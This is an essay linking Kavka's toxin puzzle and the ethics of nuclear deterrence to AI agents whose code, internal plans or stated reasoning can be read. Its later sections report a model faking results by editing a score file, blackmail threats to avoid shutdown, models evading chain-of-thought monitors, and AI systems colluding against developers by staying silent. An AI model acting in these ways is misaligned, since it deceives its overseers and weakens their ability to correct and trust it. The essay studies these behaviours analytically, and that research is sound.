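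This explanation assumes that forming an intention is something you do. Daniel Farrell denies this, according to Pustoszkin's recent Polish article, *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*. Farrell thinks that forming an intention is more like coming to believe something than like choosing an act, so we shouldn't call it right or wrong. In his view, we can only call people good or bad, based on what they do.

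The toxin puzzle gives Farrell some support, since you can't form the intention just by deciding to for the sake of the million dollars. But entering a re-education programme is clearly an act. Kavka could say that it can be right to do something that will cause you to intend to do wrong, which is nearly as surprising as his original claim.

### The argument against nuclear deterrence

Kavka finds the Wrongful Intentions Principle at least implicit in Abelard, Aquinas and Kant, and gives several reasons for its appeal. If a man plans a murder but his intended victim dies of a heart attack first, we think the man is just as bad as a murderer. If he instead changes his mind, we think he has corrected a moral fault. We also tend to treat an intention as the first part of the act. These reasons seem to apply equally to conditional intentions.

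Anthony Kenny and other writers used the principle to condemn nuclear deterrence. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, sets out the argument like this:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a government has to threaten in order to deter an attack.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
3. A credible policy of nuclear deterrence requires a conditional intention to use the weapons in those ways.
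4. So nuclear deterrence is wrong, even if it works and nobody ever uses the weapons.

Step 1 usually rests on two traditional rules of just war: the harm you do must be proportionate to the good you aim at, and you must not intentionally kill noncombatants. A limited strike on a remote base might satisfy both. But McMahan thinks threats of limited strikes deter mainly because such strikes could escalate into something far worse.

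According to Kavka, Kenny defended step 2 with a dilemma. If you are certain that the enemy will never attack, you can't intend to retaliate. If you are not certain, you might end up retaliating, so it is wrong to form the intention. Kavka answers that forming the intention is permissible if the risk is low enough, and that Kenny gives no reason to demand certainty beyond repeating the principle.

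Another defender of the principle, James Sterba, gives the example of a gunman who will shoot you unless you hand over your money. He expects you to pay, but it is still wrong of him to intend to shoot you if you don't. Kavka replies that the gunman isn't preventing anything unjust. If you had stolen the money from him, and he needed it at once for an operation to save his child's life, it would be less clear that his intention was wrong.

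I think this reply overlooks the important fact that nation N's nuclear deterrent threatens people who have done nothing, whereas Kavka's gunman threatens the thief. To match nation N, the gunman would have to intend to shoot the children of the thief's neighbour if the thief kept the money. Many people who sympathise with him in Kavka's version would condemn him in this one. Kavka could say that one child's life is too little to justify such a threat but that millions of lives might be enough. His argument would then depend on the size of the stakes, and the example would give it little support.

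### McMahan's objections

McMahan opposes nuclear deterrence but rejects this argument against it. He asks whether the ban on intending to use the weapons is absolute. If the ban isn't absolute, good enough consequences can override it, and a defender of deterrence can say that the intention is a small evil compared with a nuclear war. If it is absolute, he argues, deterring an attack is as wrong as destroying a city, because duties that nothing can override are equally strong and equally wrong to break.

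Few opponents of nuclear deterrence seem to believe that it is as wrong as carrying out the attack it threatens. The American Catholic bishops, for example, said it was wrong to intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterrence, but they conditionally accepted deterrence. They would hardly have accepted bombing cities on the same terms.

Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, answers that two acts can both be forbidden without being equally wrong. If you had to fire one of two six-chamber pistols at a baby, one with five bullets and the other with six, you should choose the one with five, though nothing would normally justify firing either. This answers the claim about equal wrongness well, but an absolutist still has to say that nation N must give up its deterrent even if millions of people will die as a result.

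McMahan also compares two imaginary countries to show that the argument focuses on the wrong thing. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have been persuaded that such intentions are wrong, so they have deliberately not decided what they would do. Their enemies sense this and are more likely to attack. Suppose that Sinceria has a 2% chance of being attacked and a 90% chance of then retaliating, while Incertia's chances are 10% and 30%. Sinceria then has a 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% chance of using its weapons, and Incertia has a 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% chance. The argument condemns only Sinceria's policy, although Incertia's leaders are more likely to kill millions of people.

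In McMahan's other example, you are a head of state who would never use nuclear weapons, and nobody can fire them without your order. You could safely prevent an attack by bluffing. But to keep your secret, you would have to let your officers go on intending to fire if you told them to. McMahan thinks you would have a duty to bluff, while the argument implies that bluffing would be wrong because of what the officers intend.

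Dworkin replies that the officers intend only to obey orders. I don't find this convincing, because they know which order they are waiting for and what will happen if they obey it. I find him more persuasive when he says that we should judge the head of state by what she herself is prepared to do, and she isn't prepared to kill anyone.

McMahan proposes a different objection to deterrence, which is that it is wrong to risk doing something terrible, or to support a policy that risks other people doing it in your name. Under this principle, Incertia's policy is at least as bad as Sinceria's, and the safe bluff is permissible. But McMahan allows that the consequences of disarming could be bad enough to override the principle. Kavka could accept this qualified principle, since he already thinks a leader should weigh the risk of retaliating against the lives she hopes to save. They would then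 disagree mainly about how large the risks are.

The answer depends heavily on how likely an attack would be without the threat. In the earlier example, the chance was 40%, and the intention saved 18 million lives on average. If the chance had been 4%, the expected deaths without the threat would be 0.04 × 50 million = 2 million, the same as with it. Any further danger would then make the threat worse than doing nothing. One such danger, which Pustoszkin describes, is that a government might wrongly believe the enemy had launched a missile and "retaliate" first. She notes that during the Cuban missile crisis, confusion among submarine commanders nearly led to a nuclear war that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted.

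### Whether a legitimate threat justifies carrying it out

Kenny argues from the wrongness of an act to the wrongness of intending it. Dworkin thinks justification can pass from the threat to the act, so that if you are entitled to threaten people with something, you need no separate moral justification for doing it when the threat fails.

Suppose a government announces that drunk drivers must pay into a fund for the victims of road accidents, including accidents they had nothing to do with. Without the announcement, it wouldn't be allowed to take money from a drunk driver who had hurt nobody. But once it has warned people, it may collect the money, because drivers could have avoided the fine by staying sober and had no right to drive drunk. The legitimacy of the warning therefore carries over to the fine.

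Gauthier once used a similar principle to defend retaliation as rational, but Dworkin uses his own to condemn nuclear deterrence as immoral. A government could appeal to self-defence to justify threatening an aggressor, but not to justify threatening noncombatants. In Dworkin's view, bombing noncombatants is wrong because threatening them is wrong, not the other way round.

He considers the reply that enemy civilians also benefit from deterrence, because fear of nuclear war makes conventional wars less likely. He doubts that anyone has evidence that this benefit outweighs the danger to them. He also thinks that a government can't impose such a risk on foreigners for their own good, and that making someone the target of intentional harm is wrong in a special way.

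Kavka objects that it is too strict to require that the people you put at risk benefit. We quarantine people with contagious diseases, for instance, without showing that they will be better off. But unlike a child in an enemy city, a person in quarantine is a danger to others, even if it isn't his fault.

Dworkin's principle also doesn't help you decide whether to drink the toxin. He distinguishes being entitled to do something from having a reason to do it. Nobody doubts that you are entitled to drink the toxin, but in the afternoon you still need a reason to drink it. He agrees with Kavka and Lewis that you have no reason to carry out a threat that has failed.

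### Bluffing

If you can bluff convincingly, you don't need a wrongful intention, so you are not in a Special Deterrent Situation. Kavka thinks this would usually be possible, but McMahan doubts that a democracy could do it with nuclear weapons, because politicians couldn't campaign on a promise to bluff. The crews would still have to be willing to fire, because the enemy would soon discover a bluff that involved everyone.

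Pustoszkin mentions a British practice that comes close to a one-person bluff. Each new prime minister writes a secret letter with instructions for using the country's nuclear submarines in case an attack kills both the prime minister and the deputy. Officials destroy the letter unread at the end of the term. A prime minister could presumably forbid retaliation in the letter without anyone knowing, but the submarine crews would still have to be ready to retaliate if ordered.

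A government could instead put off deciding whether to retaliate, as Incertia's leaders do. Kavka thinks the nation still collectively intends to retaliate if it has the weapons and plans for using them, and would probably use them after an attack. He also worries that this policy would deter less reliably, especially if the enemy one day had a leader willing to gamble.

Bluffing is likely to fail in nation N, but Kavka notes that a leader can bluff while she tries to corrupt herself by acquiring the real intention. So the attempt may be worth making even if it will probably fail.

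### Automatic retaliation

Another way to deter an attack without intending to retaliate is to build a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka says that the machine has no intentions, and that its builder intends to prevent an attack and at most to risk killing people. He thinks that whether the risk is justified depends mainly on the harms, benefits and probabilities.

The machine does not necessarily make the killing less likely. Suppose that a leader who sincerely intends to retaliate has a 2% chance of being attacked, and a 50% chance of relenting if she is. Replacing her with a machine might lower the chance of an attack to 1%, because the enemy can't hope that the machine will relent. But the machine will always fire if there is an attack, so the chance of retaliation is 1% either way.

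Dworkin compares two imaginary devices that can each deflect half of the enemy's missiles. One sends them to enemy cities you have chosen as targets. The other can only send them back where they came from. If the enemy keeps its missiles near cities, both devices might kill the same number of civilians. Dworkin thinks you may use only the device that returns the missiles.

He explains this by what each plan needs to work. If you rely on threatening cities and the enemy evacuates them, you have to find new ways of endangering those people. If you only return the missiles and the enemy moves its launchers to a desert, your plan needs no change, because you weren't using the danger to civilians, even though you foresaw it.

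Kavka replies that we may learn something about your values from this difference, but that it doesn't make threatening cities wrong. If dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out of the window, even though it could injure people in the street. But throwing it out would save you just as well if the street were empty. So the example supports the device that returns missiles, not the one that depends on civilians being in danger.

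In *The Doomsday Machine*, Alexander defends automatic penalties aimed at a different kind of target, individual criminals. He imagines a satellite that detects every crime and the criminal's state of mind, and kills anyone who commits a crime knowingly and without an excuse, even for deliberate overparking. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it once it has detected a crime. This seems monstrously harsh, but Alexander compares it to hiding your valuables from a burglar who has phoned to say that he has a weak heart and might die if he has to search for them. You may surely still hide them, and Alexander can find no relevant difference between doing so and using the satellite.

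Alexander concludes that a penalty can be legitimate even if it is far worse than the offender deserves, as long as the offender had no right to do what triggered it and had fair warning. Such an offender has knowingly taken a bad gamble. Alexander leaves open whether people may impose such a penalty when they could still show mercy. If they may not, he says, they have an incentive to let a machine impose it instead.

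His defence of automatic penalties doesn't extend to nation N. Its rival's leaders would be taking a risk if they attacked, but most of the dead would be people who did nothing to trigger the retaliation. Warning these people wouldn't help, because they can't call off the attack. A machine that punished only the leaders would fit his conditions much better.

### Limiting the Wrongful Intentions Principle

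Pustoszkin describes three ways to escape the first paradox: deny that the leader who forms the intention is good, deny that she is rational, or give up the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Pustoszkin also suggests that retaliation might be justified if it stopped the aggressor from attacking other countries later. The leader would then have no conclusive reasons against retaliating, so she would not be in a Special Deterrent Situation.

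In 1978 Kavka was inclined to limit the principle but said he saw no entirely satisfactory way out. In his later book, he argued more firmly that the principle should not apply to intentions that would do harm if carried out but are worth having for their autonomous benefits. He thinks people find the principle obvious because they have ordinary intentions in mind. He also reworded it to forbid *forming* an intention to do wrong. This lets him agree with his critics that there is something wrong with the intention and with the person who has it, while denying that she was wrong to form it.

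This is a reasonable answer to the first paradox if you accept his assumption about very large stakes. The other two remain, because a good leader still can't form the intention without becoming worse. Kavka imagines three leaders in her position. One refuses to corrupt herself and lets the attack happen, and we may suspect that she cares too much about her own purity. Another succeeds in corrupting herself, and we may wonder how good she was to begin with. The third sincerely tries to corrupt herself but can't. Kavka thinks we are inclined to admire her most, although she is the only one who fails at what she set out to do.

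## AI agents whose intentions can be read

Kavka's good leader can't form the intention to retaliate without changing her character, but the designers of an AI system can shape its dispositions before it faces a choice. Other people or systems may be able to check those dispositions. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, note that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors. AI systems might meet both quite often, because other agents can copy or inspect their code.

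### Three things a scanner could read

For an AI system, Kavka's scanner could read source code, internal representations or stated reasoning. Programmers write the source code, but little of a language model's code bears on any particular choice, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numerical weights adjusted during training. Internal representations are the patterns of activity these weights produce while the model processes text. Stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is text the model generates before it answers.

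Suppose the billionaire makes his offer to an AI system. If its code is simple enough, reading it would show what the system will do with the vial in the afternoon. Its internal representations might show what it is planning at midnight. Its stated reasoning would show only what it writes about its plans, which is closer to a person muttering "I will drink that toxin" than to a brain scan.

The billionaire would also have to decide what counts as an intention in a machine. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a definition designed for algorithms. Under this definition, an agent's intentions depend on its beliefs about what causes what. If a robot surgeon operates to save a patient and the operation kills him, the robot caused his death but didn't intend it. This separates a system's aims from the side effects of its actions. But the billionaire pays for having settled on drinking the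 toxin later, and a system can aim at the million without having settled on that.

### Programs that read each other

The clearest results are about source code. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. These are your points in a common version:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
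|---|---:|---:|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you score more by defecting. If you play only once, both of you will defect and get 1 point each, although you would both prefer 3.

In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the use of such programs back to McAfee in 1984 and Rubinstein in 1998. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain the idea with a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise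 defects:

1. If you and the other player both submit CliqueBot, each program reads a copy of itself and cooperates, so you get 3 points.
2. If you submit anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, so you get at most 1.
3. The same is true for the other player, so neither of you gains by switching.

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so being able to read each other makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

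Once a person in CliqueBot's position had checked that the other player was going to cooperate, she would have a reason to reconsider, since she could defect and get 5 points instead of 3. CliqueBot can't do this because its code has no step for reconsidering whether to cooperate.

One program might be written to drink the toxin at noon, and another to calculate at noon which act will be best from then on and perform it. A scanner that reads code can detect that the second program won't drink, so the billionaire pays only the first, which ends up with $990,000. Making the second program easier to read wouldn't help it, because the scanner would only predict with more certainty that it won't drink.

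This doesn't show that drinking is rational. Gauthier's critics can compare the first program to a person strapped to the couch, since whoever wrote it made the only real choice before midnight. The program's owner must also be unable to replace it after the money arrives at ten in the morning. Otherwise she will want to install one that refuses to drink, and a billionaire who knows this won't pay. A readable program is therefore a form of precommitment, and it works only if the code that someone reads is the code that later runs.

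### Beyond exact copies

CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, even though they follow the same rule.

Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied a sturdier program in 2022. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Two DupocBots seem to face an endless regress, because each would have to prove that the other had proved that it would cooperate, and so on. But Critch and his colleagues showed that they cooperate as long as the length limit is high enough. The argument relies on a version of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, and goes roughly like this:

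1. Let *C* be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself.
2. You can prove from the code that if a short enough proof of *C* exists, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *C* true.
3. By Löb's theorem, if you can prove that *C* is true if it is provable, then you can prove *C*.
4. So a proof of *C* exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

This resembles Velleman's self-fulfilling belief, but DupocBot has no competing wish, such as your wish to avoid the illness. It cooperates once it has the proof, although it could score higher by defecting.

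A program can also simulate its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Suppose this probability is 10%. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain is about ten programs long on average and always ends in cooperation. A program that always defects would score 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 against one of them, so you would do better to submit a copy and get 3. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 1.8 more on average and the process may never end.

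In practice, agents will often have only partial knowledge of each other. Duclaux and colleagues study this by giving each program only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could survive in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

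A simpler model shows how accurate recognition might need to be for cooperation. Suppose each CliqueBot has probability *q* of correctly telling whether its opponent is a copy, and that their errors are independent. Two CliqueBots score 1 + 3*q* − *q*² each on average, while a program that always defects averages 5 − 4*q* against a CliqueBot. Against a CliqueBot, submitting another CliqueBot is therefore better than submitting the defector if *q* is above about 63%.

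Cooperation between AI systems can be bad for everyone else. Developers may want AI systems to report each other's misconduct. If each system is tempted to report but both prefer that neither does, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means colluding against the developers by staying silent. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn about using AI systems to police each other. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should therefore control how much such systems can learn about one another.

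### Experiments with language models

Until recently, people had to write programs like CliqueBot by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write them. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names. Its accuracy was still 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

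Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten separate runs, the agents wrote new programs ten times, and each pair of programs played for ten rounds. They told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it would help. Before writing a new program, each agent could read its opponent's previous one.

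All three kinds of agent generally did best against cooperative agents, but the cooperative agents lost only moderately to exploitation. In a model of evolutionary competition based on the prisoner's dilemma results, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over.

We can't learn much about commitment from these results. The games were repeated, so an agent could cooperate simply because it expected retaliation if it defected. The agents could also rewrite their programs, so an opponent's last program was evidence about its next one but didn't constrain it. The programs read opponents' code mostly at the start, and later relied more on the history of play.

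Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player can either split an endowment equally or keep it all. A language model first reads both players' strategies and works out which choice the decider's strategy requires. Of the nine strategies Glass tested, the best was to share with exactly those who would share with you. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last.

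Glass used written strategies partly because reading arbitrary code had worked badly. In an open 2013 tournament, entrants' programs received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. A language model can recognise that two differently worded strategies are equivalent, although it may misread one.

But the players in this game can't go back on their strategies. When it is time to share, the language model that acts as referee applies the player's written rule without giving her a chance to change her mind. This gives the players a commitment that you lack in the toxin puzzle.

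### Plans inside a trained model

Reading a trained model's plans is harder, because nobody wrote them down. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that a language model writing rhyming verse could pick a rhyme word before writing the line that leads up to it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes stronger evidence from the company's Claude models. When Claude writes a couplet, researchers can already detect the planned rhyme word at the start of the line. If they replace the model's internal pattern for that word with the pattern for another, Claude writes a different line.

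*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind that summary, explains the method, called the Jacobian lens. The researchers measured how small changes in the model's activity at each stage of processing would affect the words it produced then or later, and averaged these effects over a thousand texts. They can use these averages to translate a pattern of activity into a list of words that the pattern tends to make the model produce.

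The lens can reveal aims that a model hasn't stated. When Claude Opus 4.6 faked an improvement by editing a file of scores, the lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values. For another model, which researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even when the model's answer looked unremarkable.

This evidence would not be enough for the billionaire to conclude that Claude intended to drink the toxin, and so to pay. When the researchers asked Claude to think about citrus fruit while it copied out a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange", although Claude had no plan to write about oranges. So if "drink" appeared in the lens at midnight, Claude might have settled on drinking, or it might only be thinking about it. The rhyme experiment is better evidence of a plan, because swapping the rhyme word changed what Claude went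 on to write, but that plan covered only one line of verse. The researchers also describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary.

The toxin puzzle also requires a plan that lasts until the next afternoon. A language model's internal activity normally doesn't carry over from one conversation to another, so only the model's weights and any notes it has kept connect midnight with the afternoon. The billionaire might do better to run a thousand copies of the model through the afternoon and count how many drink, instead of reading the model's activity at midnight.

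This would work only if the copies couldn't tell they were being tested. A copy that suspected a test would have a reason to drink, because drinking would help to win the money. The real model has no such reason in the afternoon. Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model never did, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

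### Stated reasoning

A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its internal activity, but it may leave out what matters. The lens showed Claude's suspicion that the blackmail scenario was staged before Claude had written anything.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

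Future models might write down less of their reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety researchers feared that other companies would take Astra's design further, until people could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

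### How models answer questions about prediction

Asking a model about decision theory is another way to learn how it would treat a commitment. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. According to the blog post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, they found that more capable models were more likely to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, a post from June 2025, reported that every model tested gave this answer, though none mentioned functional or updateless decision theory.

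*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the question informally with seven models in early 2026, and they all left the $1,000. When the author reduced the million-dollar prize to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek calculated that leaving the $1,000 would pay only if the predictor was right more than 99.95% of the time. The threshold formula for the toxin gives the same answer if the prize is $1,001 and the illness costs $1,000. Grok did a similar calculation but still left the $1,000. These were single conversations, so they are weak evidence about what the models would usually say.

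The questions from 2024 grew into a larger test called DTBench. Epoch AI describes it as 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether to take both boxes. Guessing would get about 40% of the 407 right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98%. So the best models can work out what each decision theory recommends, but their scores don't show which recommendation they would follow.

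Training can change which decision theory a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Cooperating in effect lowered a copy's own score by one point and raised the other copy's by two. For each scenario, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored each one against the other 15, and rewarded those that beat the average. If eight copies cooperated and eight defected, the defectors would average about 1.07 points and the cooperators about −0.07. The training therefore reinforced defection, although the copies would have done best if they had all cooperated.

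Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory was correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two changed the other way. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 of their answers. The researchers chose a simplified setting to make the effect easy to see, so it may be much weaker in ordinary training.

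*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* examined more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models, rather than the models' opinions. When the other player's choices matched their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. This suggests that they respond to how well their own choice predicts the other player's.

The published descriptions of these tests don't mention the toxin puzzle, and *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the cases still to be tried. We can't infer a model's answer to the toxin puzzle from its answer to Newcomb's problem, because an evidential decision theorist leaves the $1,000 but refuses the toxin. A model that favours functional decision theory might say that it would drink. Testing whether it actually would requires giving it a benefit in return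 for a commitment, then letting it choose whether to keep the commitment when doing so would bring no further benefit.

### Promises between people and AI systems

People and AI systems may want to make deals with each other that have the same structure as Gauthier's two harvests. Suppose a developer suspects that a model has hidden goals, and offers it something it values in return for revealing them. Once the model has revealed them, the developer has nothing more to gain from it by honoring the offer.

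The developer can deal with this in the ways Schelling suggested, such as signing a contract with a third party, because the billionaire's rules don't apply here. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how models behave in strategic situations, includes some prompts in which the other party only states an intention and others in which it signs a binding contract with penalties and independent monitoring. A developer making a deal with a model would want to offer something closer to the contract.

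But the model also has to believe that the contract exists. Developers control most of what a model reads, and they often test it with invented scenarios. Suppose the model gains 100 from the payment and loses 60 by revealing its goals. It should accept only if it is more than 60% confident that the developer will pay. If half the offers are tests in which nobody pays, its confidence should be at most 50%, even if the developer honours every real offer. The developer could raise that confidence by also paying when the offer is a test.

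Now suppose that a model asks for extra computing time today and promises to spend tomorrow checking its own work for mistakes. By tomorrow it has had the computing time, and nobody will know how carefully it checks. The developer then has reason to doubt the promise. Four obstacles can prevent deals like these, and only one of them is Kavka's:

| Obstacle | Kind | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
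| The developer can't tell what the model plans to do | Technical | Better ways of reading the model |
| Someone may retrain or replace the model before it has to act | Technical | Proof that the same model will act |
| The model can't check that an offer is genuine | Technical, and partly legal | Independent verification that the model can trust |
| When the time comes, the model will judge the act afresh and see no reason to perform it | Kavka's | An outside incentive, or a model that deliberates differently |

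Designers can build an agent that keeps its promises without reconsidering them, an option you don't have at midnight in the toxin puzzle. Bratman thought this strategy might suit an artificial planner, though he rejected it for people. Gauthier would call such an agent rational and Parfit would call it usefully irrational, but both could advise the designers to build it.

I doubt that designers should want a model to keep every promise without reconsidering. Such a model would keep a promise to another AI system to hide something from the people supervising it. Designers would have to limit which promises bind the model, and anyone making a deal with it would need to know those limits.

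### Races to commit

Kavka's obstacle to intending an act you will have no reason to perform is useful when the commitment is a threat. When Schelling's driver threatens to crash into other drivers, they can doubt that he really intends to do it. A program can carry out such a threat without checking whether doing so would achieve anything.

Suppose two AI agents are in a dispute and can read each other's code. If neither commits itself, they compromise and each gets 0. If only one commits to never giving way, the other reads this and gives in, so the first gains 10 and the second loses 10. If both commit before either has read the other, neither gives way and they lose 100 each. Let *c* be the probability that the other agent commits before it can read you:

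1. If you commit, you can expect 10(1 − *c*) − 100*c* = 10 − 110*c*.
2. If you wait, you can expect −10*c*.
3. So you should commit if *c* is less than 10%.

Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early if it thinks the other probably won't. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits 10% of the time, so both commit in 1% of disputes. Each loses an average of 1 per dispute, so both would be better off if neither could commit.

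Agents that are better at reading each other's intentions make the problem of threats worse in one way, because a threat helps the agent making it only if the other agent can see it. Each agent also has a reason to act before it has read the other's intentions. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent can't sincerely make an apocalyptic threat, but a badly designed agent could bind itself to one in a fraction of a second. Like Kavka's automatic retaliator, it would then carry out the threat even if its makers regretted it.

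One defence is to build agents that refuse to give way to anyone who committed without reading them first. If others know about this policy, they gain nothing by committing early. But the policy is itself a threat to let a disaster happen rather than give way, and it would fail against an agent that had committed before learning of it.

Agents may also disagree about who deserves punishment. One of Glass's strategies refuses to share with anyone who is generous to exploiters, including those who share with everybody. Another refuses to share with anyone who would exploit an unconditional sharer. Both are meant to support cooperation, but when they meet, each takes everything from the other. In Glass's game they lose only some money, but two agents committed to enforcing different rules could lose 100 each in the dispute above.

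Designers could instead prevent agents from making binding threats until they have read each other, or let a person cancel a threat before the agent carries it out. An opponent who knew this would be less likely to give in to a threat that could be cancelled, so an agent would gain less by threatening first.
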